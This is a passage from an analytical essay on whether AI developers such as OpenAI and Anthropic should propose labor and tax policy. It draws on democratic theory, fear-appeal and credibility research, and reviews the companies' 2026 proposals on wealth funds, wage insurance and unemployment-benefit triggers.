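The political scientist Roger Pielke would be more permissive. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), he distinguishes an issue advocate, who tries to narrow a decision to one option, from an honest broker, who widens or clarifies the range of options and leaves the choice to others. He considers both roles legitimate in a democracy. He objects to what he calls stealth issue advocacy, in which an advocate presents a preference as if it followed from the science. On this view, a company may draft a tax bill, provided it doesn't present the draft as neutral expertise.

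The same condition would allow an openly funded campaign. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) comes close to Pielke's position. It rejects astroturfing (paid campaigning disguised as a grassroots movement) and promises to argue "directly, transparently, and in our own name". For Moriarty and Hussain, paying to get a law passed is even further from a functionary's job than drafting it. Scherer and Palazzo would also have trouble with such a campaign, because their model relies on the better argument winning, and an advertising budget doesn't make an argument better. Bachrach and Baratz draw attention to campaigns that never take place, because legislators who know that a company can spend heavily against them may never propose a tax it dislikes.

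A developer that advocates openly can answer the charge of deception, but openness doesn't make political influence more equal. Each voter has one vote, while a developer may have a political budget larger than that of every union whose members it employs. The more lopsided the spending, the weaker a vote for the company's bill is as evidence of what the public wanted. This doesn't set an exact limit, but it is a reason to worry more about a $100 million campaign than about a white paper with the same content.

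Suppose a developer has a model that greatly speeds up drug discovery and announces that it will release the model only once Congress passes the tax. Congress can still vote no, but patients would then wait longer for new drugs. On the democratic view, a company may not do this, even if the tax is a good one. Setting such a condition is no longer advice, so Pielke's roles don't cover it. The open debate that Scherer and Palazzo want excludes threats, and a company that sets conditions for its supervisors is no longer acting as their functionary.

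A company may still hold back a model it considers dangerous, but its decision to release should depend on the danger, not on how the legislature votes. If it withholds a model because it helps people build weapons, it should release the model once the safeguards work, whatever Congress has done about taxes. The case is harder when a company sincerely believes its model will put millions out of work unless the government supports them. It could reasonably delay while it explains the danger, and then release the model gradually. But if it accepts only the tax it proposed, and not a wage subsidy or shorter working week that the legislature prefers, the company is choosing the policy itself.

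Companies more often use this kind of pressure against a law than for one. In May 2023 Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, then still a draft. Two days later he said that OpenAI had no plans to leave. A company may leave a market whose rules it can't meet, and legislators benefit from knowing this in advance. But they can't easily tell an honest warning about compliance from a bargaining position, and Altman's quick reversal suggests that his warning was partly the latter.

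### Relevant to policy, but not prescriptive

Scientists who advise governments have a rule for staying out of political decisions. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) describes its reports as relevant to policy but not prescriptive. In practice, it makes conditional statements, such as how quickly emissions would have to fall to hold warming to 1.5 degrees and what various ways of cutting them would cost. It doesn't tell governments to choose 1.5 degrees or to prefer a carbon tax to a subsidy. Scientists write the assessments, and government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

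The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how well safeguards work, but recommends no particular policies. Governments nominate an advisory panel, but the report's independent writers have the final say over the text.

A company could write about the AI tax in the same way. It could estimate how much a 3 percent levy would raise at several levels of AI revenue, how much of the cost customers would bear, and how the levy would affect small developers, without recommending for or against the tax. But people trust the IPCC largely because authors from many countries check one another, outside reviewers comment on the drafts, and the panel doesn't sell oil or wind turbines. A developer that copied only the form of the IPCC's reports would look neutral without having those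 checks.

Pielke illustrates the roles of advocate and honest broker with a visitor who asks where to eat. The advocate recommends one restaurant, and the honest broker provides a guide to all of them. A developer that reviews policies for its own industry is like a restaurant owner who publishes the guide. The guide may be excellent, but a careful visitor would want to know who had checked the entries for competing restaurants.

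Even the climate panel influences which policies governments discuss. Most of the scenarios it assessed in 2014 that kept warming below 2 degrees relied on removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air later in the century. The panel did not recommend carbon removal, but it drew the attention of governments that had hardly discussed it. If a body with hundreds of independent authors has this influence, a company can't avoid it by leaving recommendations out of its forecasts.

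The IPCC rule therefore suits a company's facts much better than its policy ideas. Developers hold data on usage, capabilities and incidents that nobody else has, and they could publish it without recommendations and let outsiders check it. Anthropic supports something similar when it asks that AI labs, including itself, be required to report how customers deploy AI and how this affects workers. An openly partisan proposal for the tax would probably do less damage than a neutral-looking one, because readers know to be suspicious of partisan proposals. The outside ideas Anthropic collected in October 2025 came closer to honest brokering.

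### Silence is not neutral either

A defender of company proposals can object that silence also shapes the outcome. If developers say nothing about a tax, the existing tax code, which taxes wages more heavily, stays in place, and developers benefit from it.

Lukes discusses a case that supports this. The political scientist Matthew Crenson compared two neighboring steel cities in Indiana that both had filthy air. East Chicago passed a clean-air law in 1949, but Gary, which U.S. Steel had founded and still dominated, did not pass one until 1962. For much of that time the company did not need to fight a law, because local politicians guessed how it would react and avoided the subject. By keeping quiet about its position, U.S. Steel may have delayed the law more effectively than it could have by opposing it.

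So requiring developers to stay silent would not remove their influence, and legislators would have to guess what they want. OpenAI itself says that companies building the technology have a responsibility to be clear about their policy positions. Without drafting a bill, a developer can answer a committee's questions, publish its data and disclose how each version of a tax would affect its profits. It can also announce that it won't fight a tax that Congress designs. U.S. Steel gave no such assurance in Gary. Although this commitment would cost the company more than most white papers do, it would remove the fear that kept Gary's politicians quiet and leave every decision about the tax to Congress.

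Another problem with the objection is that legislators chose the existing law. A tax code that Congress enacted has some democratic authority, even if AI is making it obsolete. A company that wants to replace it has to win support for the change, while staying silent at least leaves in place a law that legislators once voted for. This defense of silence is reasonable while unemployment is close to 4 percent, but weak if incomes are collapsing.

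### Asking the public

Companies can try to gain some democratic authority by consulting people about their proposals. OpenAI opened an email inbox for comments on its April ideas and announced discussions at a new workshop in Washington. By June 9 it had received more than 400 responses, closed the inbox and begun reviewing possible recipients of its research grants. In its update, OpenAI did not summarize the responses or explain how they would change the proposals.

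Four hundred emails are a useful source of criticism, but the people who write to a policy inbox are rarely a cross-section of the public. A think tank hoping for a grant is more likely to have sent one than a paralegal worried about her job. OpenAI can also ignore all 400 emails without anyone being able to take it to court, whereas US agencies have legal duties to consider comments when they change binding rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a detailed markup of OpenAI's blueprint written for the Institute for Security and Technology, describes these duties under the Administrative Procedure Act. An agency has to give notice, take comments and have a reasoned basis for each change, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency ignores a serious objection.

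A company can give the public real influence over its own product more easily than over national policy. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the result, so the participants could see that their votes had changed something. Salvaggio points out that OpenAI called in its April paper for "structured ways for public input" into how developers align their models, although it "could implement this tomorrow" without waiting for a government.

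For the AI tax, a similar exercise could show whether people prefer a levy on companies to a tax on consumption, and how they would spend the money. Legislators would learn from it, especially if an independent organization drew the sample and wrote the questions. But the participants would not have authorized the tax on behalf of everyone else it would affect.

### Can legislatures draft without the companies?

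The view that these choices belong to democratic bodies would be of little practical use if legislators could only choose among texts that companies had written. The US Congress has had other texts to consider, but few of those texts address the most serious scenarios.

GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* reviews six bills introduced between March 15, 2025 and March 15, 2026 specifically to assess or address AI's effects on work. They are the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, the Economy of the Future Commission Act, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, the Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act, the AI Workforce Training Act and the Workforce of the Future Act.

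They focus on collecting better data and training workers. GovAI doubts whether anyone can reliably tell which layoffs AI caused or which workers it will displace next. It also doubts whether pilots, grants and employer tax credits could grow quickly enough in a severe disruption. It suggests that a fuller response would also include stronger unemployment insurance, policies that adjust to the scale of the damage, and plans for a drastic change in the labor market.

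Anthropic's June framework covers all three gaps. A legislative aide who wanted to fill them that month would have found a company's text already written, which is the kind of agenda-setting Bachrach and Baratz would have looked for. But the gaps don't prove that Congress can't draft its own legislation. GovAI also warns that overreacting to fears of job loss could waste money, and a legislator who doubts Amodei's forecast has good reason to start with measurement.

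Nextgov's *AI's impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025) describes proposals for benchmarks that would measure how well AI can automate tasks or occupations. The National Science Foundation would also run a recurring prize competition for accurate short-term forecasts of AI's effects on jobs, with $6 million over five fiscal years. Anthropic's $200 million for research on promising policies is more than thirty times as much. Congress can afford more, but on these figures a private company will fund far more of the research that legislators later rely on.

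Legislators have other sources of advice. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Aims to Map AI's Impact on US Workforce* reports that witnesses on the PREPARE Act largely supported its plans for more labor market data. Carol Rogers, who directs the Indiana Business Research Center, asked for common definitions of AI adoption so that policymakers could "compare apples to apples". Rogers, who doesn't sell tokens, was making a modest request, but the token calculation shows how much money can depend on a definition.

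Congress also has plenty of draft legislation. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* describes a 269-page bipartisan House discussion draft that covers the safety of frontier models, layoffs, workers who raise concerns about AI, and federal monitoring of the labor market. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it the same week as OpenAI's blueprint. American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* lists another workforce bill, Senator Mark Warner's Workforce Transparency Act of 2026, which is not among GovAI's six.

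Passing any of this is harder. According to a statement on the website of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that focuses on workers, the Senate had yet to consider comprehensive legislation almost two years after a bipartisan group of senators published a roadmap for AI policy. Company drafts don't help much with this problem unless the company also backs them with money and lobbyists, which again raises the worry about unequal influence.

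Khan worries about a legislature that passes a company's text without understanding it well enough to change it. She argues that policymakers need their own capacity to develop policy, because merely "ratifying private companies' proposals" would not meet the spirit of a democratic process. A legislator who can't say what would happen if she changed a definition isn't really choosing it, even if she votes for it. Congress once had more help with this from its Office of Technology Assessment, which analyzed technical questions and compared policy options for members from the 1970s until Congress closed it in 1995. Pielke regards the office as an example of honest brokering.

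Companies can also shape a law after Congress has passed it. OpenAI wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates frontier models, to work with developers and others on ways to measure recursive self-improvement. Khan grants that some industry input is unavoidable, because the companies have much of the expertise. But whoever defines the measure also defines what counts as dangerous, so even a neutrally written law would in effect be the industry's if it relied on the industry's benchmark. She would have the methods published and validated by independent experts, with CAISI keeping final authorship.

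This dependence varies by subject. No government agency has an agreed method for measuring recursive self-improvement, and CAISI would struggle to develop one without people who have worked at a frontier developer. Taxes are more familiar. Congress has lawyers who draft tax bills and a Joint Committee on Taxation that estimates their revenue. The main thing they lack for a tax on AI use is reliable figures on who sells how many tokens at what price.

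## Does a warning persuade better with a policy attached?

Even if a company is entitled to propose a policy, doing so may persuade fewer people. Psychologists have spent more than 60 years testing fear appeals, which are messages that stress a danger to try to change what people do. These experiments, most of them about health, suggest that a warning usually works better when it also tells people what to do about the danger. But other experiments suggest that people who dislike a remedy may start to doubt the problem. AI companies have reason to worry about this second result because they often propose taxes and regulation, which many legislators dislike.

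### What people do when a warning frightens them

In *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*, the communication scholar Kim Witte set out an influential theory that people judge a warning in two steps. They first consider how serious the danger is and how likely it is to affect them, and if neither worries them, they stop paying attention. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, gives the example of radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in homes and cause lung cancer. In 1988 US authorities advised 80 million households to test for it. The tests were simple and cheap, but the public hardly responded because few people felt at risk.

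People who do feel threatened then consider whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). If they are confident of both, they deal with the danger, for example by wearing sunscreen. If not, they try to reduce their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that somebody is manipulating them. Witte expects people to switch from the first response to the second when the threat starts to seem greater than their ability to avert it, so making a message scarier can lead people to avoid or reject it.

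Suppose a paralegal hears that AI may eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs. A proposal for wage insurance might convince her that a good response exists, but she can't enact it. A senator can at least introduce a bill. On Witte's theory, attaching a policy to the warning should therefore persuade the senator more than the paralegal, provided the senator thinks the policy would work and that she could get it passed.

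Witte also cites a survey of people living near two French nuclear power stations after the Chernobyl accident. On average, 11 percent wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40 percent wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened.

### How much does it help to say what to do?

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest test of these ideas, combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none, then measured their attitudes, intentions or behavior. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person who saw the frightening message ended up closer to the recommended position than about 61 percent of the comparison group.

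| Type of message | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told people that they could act or that acting would work | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Did not | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Recommended a one-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommended a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |

Messages with efficacy statements had about twice the effect of messages without them. Messages without them still worked on average, which contradicts the strongest version of the theory, that a warning without a remedy backfires.

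The messages in the first two rows came mostly from different studies, so they may have differed in other ways too. Studies that varied the efficacy statement within one experiment avoid this problem, but their results conflict. In the data that Tannenbaum and colleagues compiled from a 2009 study of smokers by Norman Wong and Joseph Cappella, the warning had an effect of 0.81 with a strong efficacy message and −0.01 with a weak one, in groups of nearly 280. In the data from a 1987 study of exercise by Sandy Wurtele and James Maddux, the warning had its largest effect, 1.42, with no efficacy message at all. Each comparison in the exercise study involved only 40 women, so chance could explain much of that result.

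Adding fear beyond a moderate level did not seem to help. Across 21 samples that included at least three levels of fear, the most frightening message did about as well as the moderate one (difference −0.05, interval −0.34 to 0.24), though the interval is too wide to rule out a modest gain or loss. Still, a company that has already described mass unemployment would probably do better to propose remedies than to describe more unemployment.

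The University of Waterloo's *Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns* contrasts the larger meta-analysis with a 2013 one by Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues, which is less encouraging about warnings on their own. The 2013 analysis covered only six studies and found that threats had a limited effect, and only when people felt able to act. Warnings can also backfire. In an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, described in *Misinformation lingers in memory*, pictures of sick children meant to show the danger of skipping vaccines increased belief in the false link between vaccines and autism.

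Most of these experiments also measure what people think or intend, which is easier to change than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles, only one of which measured behavior. In that study, as many people got a tetanus vaccine without the frightening material as with it. Climate researchers also saw effects on intentions and behavior differ when they tested messages on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. According to Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024), gloomy messages made people 12 percent more willing to share climate information, but several of the messages tested made people do less of a tedious task that paid for planting trees.

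Dolores Albarracín, who co-wrote the 2015 meta-analysis, advised against relying on fear alone. Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015) reports that she expected better results from teaching people the skills they need to change. For a legislator, the nearest equivalent is probably a briefing on how to write and fund a bill.

### Doubting the problem because of the remedy

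Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, argue that people sometimes deny a problem because they dislike the solutions usually proposed for it. If so, warnings about climate change may meet more denial than warnings about sun exposure, because a carbon tax has many more political opponents than sunscreen.

Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes an experiment in which Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, and then evaluated a proposed remedy. When the remedy was a carbon tax or another government regulation, 22 percent of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least that much. When it relied on the free market, for example through green technology, 55 percent did. The remedy made no difference to Democrats' beliefs about the climate. But liberals reacted similarly in an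 experiment on violent home break-ins, where supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

A gap of 33 percentage points is very large for an experiment in which people read a short text, and the researchers themselves wanted larger samples. The figures also compare a remedy that Republicans tend to dislike with one they tend to like. A company deciding whether to propose anything would need to know how many Republicans would have believed the forecast with no remedy attached, and the figures don't show that.

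If solution aversion carries over to AI, the choice of policy matters as much as the decision to propose one. Amodei's token tax could make a senator who hates new taxes less willing to believe that unemployment might reach 20 percent. The same senator might be more receptive if the forecast came with tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, though a colleague who dislikes subsidies for business might be less receptive.

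This is a practical argument for the honest broker's menu of options, in addition to the democratic one. Readers can take the danger seriously without accepting any particular remedy. But a long menu also gives everybody something to dislike, and Campbell and Kay's experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

In 2011, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested dire messages about climate change. Among people who strongly believed that the world is just, a dire message reduced skepticism when it presented the problem as solvable, and increased skepticism when it did not. This would be good evidence for attaching a solution, but the studies were small. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021), including Feinberg, wrote that the findings needed reassessment and proposed replications with 6,860 people. If the original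 researchers thought their result needed checking, a company shouldn't build a strategy on the 2011 studies alone.

### Does advocacy cost the messenger credibility?

Scientists often worry that people will stop trusting their facts once they recommend a policy. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in 2014 with a fictional climate scientist named Dave Wilson. Each participant read his biography and a single Facebook post representing one of six levels of advocacy, as one of the researchers explains in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*

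Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that, in a sample of 1,235 American adults, Wilson's credibility did not suffer when he discussed policy options, urged people to act, or recommended limiting carbon emissions from coal plants. It fell only when he recommended building more nuclear power plants. Both recommendations were specific, so being specific was apparently not the problem.

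With six groups of about 206 people, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a fall in credibility of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation or more, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. In a commentary on the study, the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned that scientists should not mistake them for "a green light", according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

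In a follow-up study, *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) compared a scientist who only gave information with scientists who backed either an uncontroversial or a controversial solution. Advocacy raised the scientist's credibility in some cases and lowered it in one. The effect depended largely on whether people thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or to persuade it.

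Readers had no reason to think that Wilson had a financial interest in nuclear power. An AI executive who proposes AI policy has an obvious financial interest in the result, so Kotcher's findings probably understate the risk of advocacy for such an executive.

### When the messenger is a company

Older research suggests that an interested party can be persuasive when it argues against its own interest. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, students read an interview with a criminal about the powers of the courts. He had little influence when he argued for weaker courts but persuaded the students when he argued for stronger ones.

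A frontier developer that asks for mandatory tests of its own models is in a similar position, but the request shows sincerity only to listeners who believe the tests would burden the developer. A legislator who suspects that the tests would hurt smaller rivals more has no reason to treat the request as a sacrifice. OpenAI's suggestion of free access to basic AI tools would not show sincerity in this way, because getting more people to use its product serves the company's own interest.

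Yeosun Yoon, Zeynep Gürhan-Canli and Norbert Schwarz found in 2006 that when companies with poor reputations supported good causes, their image improved if people thought the motive was sincere and got worse if they didn't. Perceived sincerity depended partly on how much a company gave compared with how much it spent advertising the gift. By that standard, Anthropic's $350 million for research and fellowships should do more for its credibility than another essay about its concern for workers, unless it spends a comparable amount publicizing it.

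Tannenbaum and colleagues' data include a small 2012 study by Kanayo Umeh that tested source credibility in a health warning. The warning had an effect of 0.25 when it came from a highly credible source and 0.06 when it came from a less credible one. Each figure comes from 134 women and has a standard error of about 0.17, so the two sources may have been equally persuasive.

### Warnings about AI and jobs

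In experiments on AI itself, researchers have mostly tested warnings without policies. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people. Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present problems such as bias and misinformation. These results count against a common fear among critics that companies use talk of distant dangers to distract the public from current ones, at least for headlines that people read once.

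In three survey experiments reported in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), the political scientist Baobao Zhang told American workers how automation was affecting jobs and would affect them in future. This is close to what a company does when it publishes forecasts without proposing policy. The information convinced the workers that automation threatened American jobs, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade, or increase their support for policies to prepare workers for the change.

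If American workers in 2026 respond as the workers in Zhang's experiments did, Amodei's strategy of warning first may change what they expect without making them want the government to do anything new. Adding a policy might not help, because support for welfare policies may be hard to change. Climate experiments have likewise changed people's beliefs about the problem more than their support for policies. Zhang also ran her experiments before ChatGPT existed, and workers who have since used AI might take a warning more personally.

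### Whom does the public trust with AI?

Americans don't have much confidence in either AI companies or the government. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Pew Research Center in April 2025, reports an August 2024 survey of 5,410 US adults. In that survey, 62 percent had not too much or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had not too much or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. These shares were only slightly lower among the AI experts Pew surveyed, at 53 percent for the government and 55 percent for companies.

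Pew asked about different jobs for companies and the government, so the similar numbers don't mean that people would be equally happy for either to write the rules. People answer more harshly when pollsters ask about companies regulating themselves. In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, 82 percent of voters said they did not trust tech executives to regulate AI. However, the group chose that question, and the phrase "tech executives" tends to draw unfavorable answers.

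These polls did not measure whether people believe a company's forecast, or whether they would object to a good law because a company had drafted it. But they do point to a difficulty with Witte's response efficacy. If 62 percent of adults doubt that the government can regulate AI effectively, many will doubt that a government remedy would work, whoever proposes it. Naming an administrator with a good record might reassure some of them, which is a practical reason to make a proposal concrete.

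### From patients to legislators

The effects seen in health campaigns could be larger or smaller for company proposals. A smoker who heeds a warning has to give up something she enjoys, repeatedly, while a legislator can act on a proposal with a single vote, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found larger effects for one-time actions. But the smoker is protecting her own lungs, while the legislator is mostly protecting other people's jobs. The legislator also has to consider party leaders, donors and voters, and has a staff who can look up what the company stands to gain.

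Solution aversion probably applies to AI warnings better than the other results do, because it already concerns politics. It may be weaker for now on subjects where the parties have not yet taken sides. Republicans in 2014 had been hearing arguments about carbon taxes for years, while few people in either party have a settled opinion about taxing tokens, though they do have opinions about taxes. I expect a company's warning to lose the least persuasive force when it comes with better data collection or testing standards, and the most when it comes with a large new tax, although the tax may be the better policy.

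Researchers could test this directly by sending three groups of legislators the same forecast of 10 to 20 percent unemployment: one group would get the forecast alone, one with a proposal to tax an AI company's revenue, and one with a proposal for free access to the company's AI tools. Half of each group would receive it from the company and half from a university economist. The results would show whether adding a policy makes the forecast more persuasive, whether it helps more when the policy costs the company money, and how much the company's name matters.

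The main obstacle is finding enough legislators. The two kinds of message in the meta-analysis, with and without efficacy statements, differed by 0.22 standard deviations. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size between two groups, researchers would need:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.22² ≈ 324 people in each group

324 × 6 groups = 1,944 people

Congress has only 535 voting members, so the researchers would have to recruit from the 7,386 state legislators. About 26 percent of them would need to take part, which would be difficult because politicians are busy, though including their staff would make it easier. Such studies are possible. In one field experiment, the political scientist Adam Zelizer randomly assigned members of a state legislature to receive briefings on bills.

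The researchers should ask participants separately whether they believe the forecast and whether they support the policy, since a tax could lower belief in the forecast while raising support for the policy. They should also offer every participant a briefing on unemployment insurance from the legislature's staff and count how many attend.

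## What do the companies propose for jobs, taxes and shared wealth?

In their economic proposals of April and June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both call for the public to share in the profits from AI and for governments to support people who lose work to it. OpenAI offered a broad list of ideas with few numbers. Anthropic tied its measures to the unemployment rate, so outsiders can check whether the help would arrive in time and who could pay for it.

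### OpenAI's ideas

OpenAI set out its ideas in a twelve-page document, according to The Decoder. The most ambitious is a public wealth fund. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* explains that the fund would invest across many companies and pay people whether or not they own shares. OpenAI has reportedly offered to start the fund with 1 to 5 percent of its own shares. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports more than a year of talks with White House officials about the plan.

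If a fund depends on gifts, each company has a reason to wait for the others to give first. A company that gives away 5 percent of its shares while its rival gives nothing leaves its own investors worse off. Senator Sanders's compulsory version would solve this problem. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, reported in June that Sanders wanted the public to own half of such companies. President Trump was also planning to discuss a public stake with AI companies, though no legal mechanism for one existed.

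Alaska has a fund of this kind, which has paid residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. This is reassuring about small dividends but is weak evidence about one large enough to live on. Since 2016, Alaska's politicians have paid less than the traditional formula provides so that they could fund other services, so a public fund doesn't guarantee anybody a particular income.

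OpenAI also suggests raising more tax from capital, including through higher capital gains taxes for top earners, higher corporate taxes and a tax on automated labor. The last would be hard to define. Suppose an accounting firm replaces ten bookkeepers with AI, while a new competitor uses the same AI but never employed any bookkeepers. If the tax applies to replaced jobs, only the older firm pays, although both now do the same work. If it applies to AI use, it is close to Amodei's token tax.

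OpenAI proposes pilot programs for a four-day week at full pay. Cutting 40 hours to 32 at the same salary raises hourly pay by 25 percent, so an employer breaks even only if each hour produces 25 percent more. An office where AI already saves that much time could afford it. A nursing home that needs somebody on duty every day would have to hire more people. In a six-month British trial in 2022, 56 of 61 organizations kept the shorter week afterward, but all of them had volunteered, presumably because they expected it to work.

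OpenAI proposes portable benefits that would follow workers from job to job. Many Americans get health insurance through an employer, so a paralegal who loses her job can lose her coverage. OpenAI also proposes safety nets that would expand quickly when conditions get worse, though it has not set the thresholds for expanding them.

Other ideas on the list would help OpenAI's own business, which sells AI and needs a great deal of power. OpenAI wants access to AI to count as basic to economic life, like literacy or electricity, and it wants faster construction of the electrical grid, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). A better grid would also help factories and households, but the new lines cost money. Amodei is clearer about who should pay. In his June essay, he argues that AI companies should absorb the increases in electricity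 rates, and Anthropic has pledged to do so.

### Anthropic at about 5 percent unemployment

Anthropic designed its framework for AI that already exists or should arrive within about a year. Whatever happens to unemployment, it wants a small government unit to track AI's spread through each sector of the economy and warn when a response is needed. It compares this unit to the Council of Economic Advisers, which the United States created for the transition after the Second World War.

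Anthropic's main proposal for an economy that still looks normal is to expand capital accounts. The federal government already puts $1,000 into an investment account for each child born from 2025 through 2028. Anthropic would make the accounts permanent and gradually open them to all working-age adults, starting with young people entering work and workers in the most exposed occupations. Owners could withdraw money to retrain or move. When it announced the framework, Anthropic pointed out that the accounts could hold only index funds. It wants to let them hold shares in AI companies.

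A decent argument for this is that shares in AI companies should do well in the same future in which AI takes over bookkeeping, so they would partly insure a bookkeeper against losing her job. But the insurance would be small. At a return of 5 percent a year after inflation, $1,000 grows to about $2,400 in 18 years. Anthropic admits that the accounts would not cushion job losses in the near term, and it wants to start them early because they need time to grow.

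Wage insurance would help sooner. Anthropic wants the government to fund it up to a cap and for a limited time, but specifies neither. The American evidence comes from a program for workers aged 50 or over who lost their jobs to foreign trade. It paid half the difference between the old salary and the new one, up to $10,000 over two years, so a worker who went from $60,000 to $40,000 would reach the cap after one year. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just over the minimum age with workers just under it. Anthropic reads their results as showing that the insurance got people back to work sooner and paid for itself, because the government spent less on unemployment benefits and collected more income tax.

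Anthropic acknowledges that results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. In the Canadian experiment, people could receive 75 percent of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found full-time work within 26 weeks. That offer was more generous than the American one, so generosity alone can't explain the difference in results. Wage insurance tops up the salary from a new job, so it also helps only people who find one. If bookkeepers, paralegals and customer service workers all lose work at once, they will compete for the same vacancies, and some may stay unemployed.

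Anthropic lists several supporting measures, and it is frank about how weak the evidence for some of them is:

| Measure | Level of unemployment | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|
| Tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy workers | About 5% | Preserve jobs in a shock, but can prop up unproductive firms and invite fraud |
| Easier occupational licensing | About 5% | Licensing reduces employment and raises prices without matching benefits |
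| Training grants | About 5% | Mixed for traditional government retraining, better for short programs tied to specific employers |
| Job-matching platforms | About 5% | Modest effects on reemployment |
| Career counseling and job search help | About 10% | Modest gains in earnings |

### Anthropic at about 10 percent

For unemployment of about 10 percent, Anthropic proposes expanding unemployment insurance and giving extra help to workers in the hardest-hit industries. It also proposes monthly payments to people who have used up their benefits, with higher payments for those who take jobs in fields short of workers, such as health care and child care.

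Young people who can't find a first job would qualify for the monthly payments after a documented period of searching. This matters because Amodei's best-known forecast concerns entry-level jobs, and graduates who have never held a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance. But the framework places these payments at the 10 percent level, which may come too late for Klein's marketing graduates.

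Anthropic cites a study that tested the usual objection to longer unemployment benefits, that they discourage people from taking jobs. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, John Coglianese and Loukas Karabarbounis looked at the Great Recession, when the length of benefits in each state depended on early estimates of unemployment that statisticians later revised. Because of errors in those estimates, some states paid benefits for longer than their true unemployment rate justified. The economists compared them with states that had the same true rate but shorter benefits, and concluded that extending benefits from 26 to 99 weeks had raised unemployment by at most 0.3 percentage points. Anthropic also cites research on the pandemic, when longer benefits helped families keep up essential spending.

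Employers started hiring again after both crises, so these studies aren't evidence against Klein's objection that more time to search for work helps only when a disruption is temporary.

### Why a trigger can fire late

The US Extended Benefits program has had a trigger for longer unemployment benefits since 1970. In states that have adopted the more responsive version of the trigger, unemployed people get 13 more weeks when the state's unemployment rate averages at least 6.5 percent over three months. The average must also be at least 10 percent higher than in the same months of either of the two previous years. If it reaches 8 percent, the extension grows to 20 weeks.

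Averaging keeps one odd month from setting off the trigger, but it also causes delay. If unemployment rises by half a point a month:

5.5, 6.0 and 6.5 percent: average 6.0, no extension

6.0, 6.5 and 7.0 percent: average 6.5, extension

The condition is met a month after unemployment first reaches 6.5 percent, and the government publishes each month's figures only in the following month. Anthropic complains that the triggers "can fire late and unevenly" and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions as a result. They are uneven partly because some states still rely on an older trigger that counts only people receiving regular unemployment insurance. People who use up those benefits drop out of the count even though they still have no job.

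The comparison with earlier years can also end the extension too soon. If unemployment rises to 9 percent and stays there, after a couple of years it is no longer higher than in the years it is compared with, so the extension stops. A rule like this suits a recession much better than a permanent loss of jobs.

Anthropic does not name a new threshold for the automatic extensions it wants. It also places the reform at 10 percent unemployment, although the existing program can start at 6.5 percent. If unemployment began at 4.2 percent and rose by half a point a month, a bookkeeper who lost her job at the start would use up the usual 26 weeks of benefits when the rate was about 7.2 percent. The rate would not reach 10 percent for nearly six more months, and until then she would depend on the triggers that Anthropic considers unreliable.

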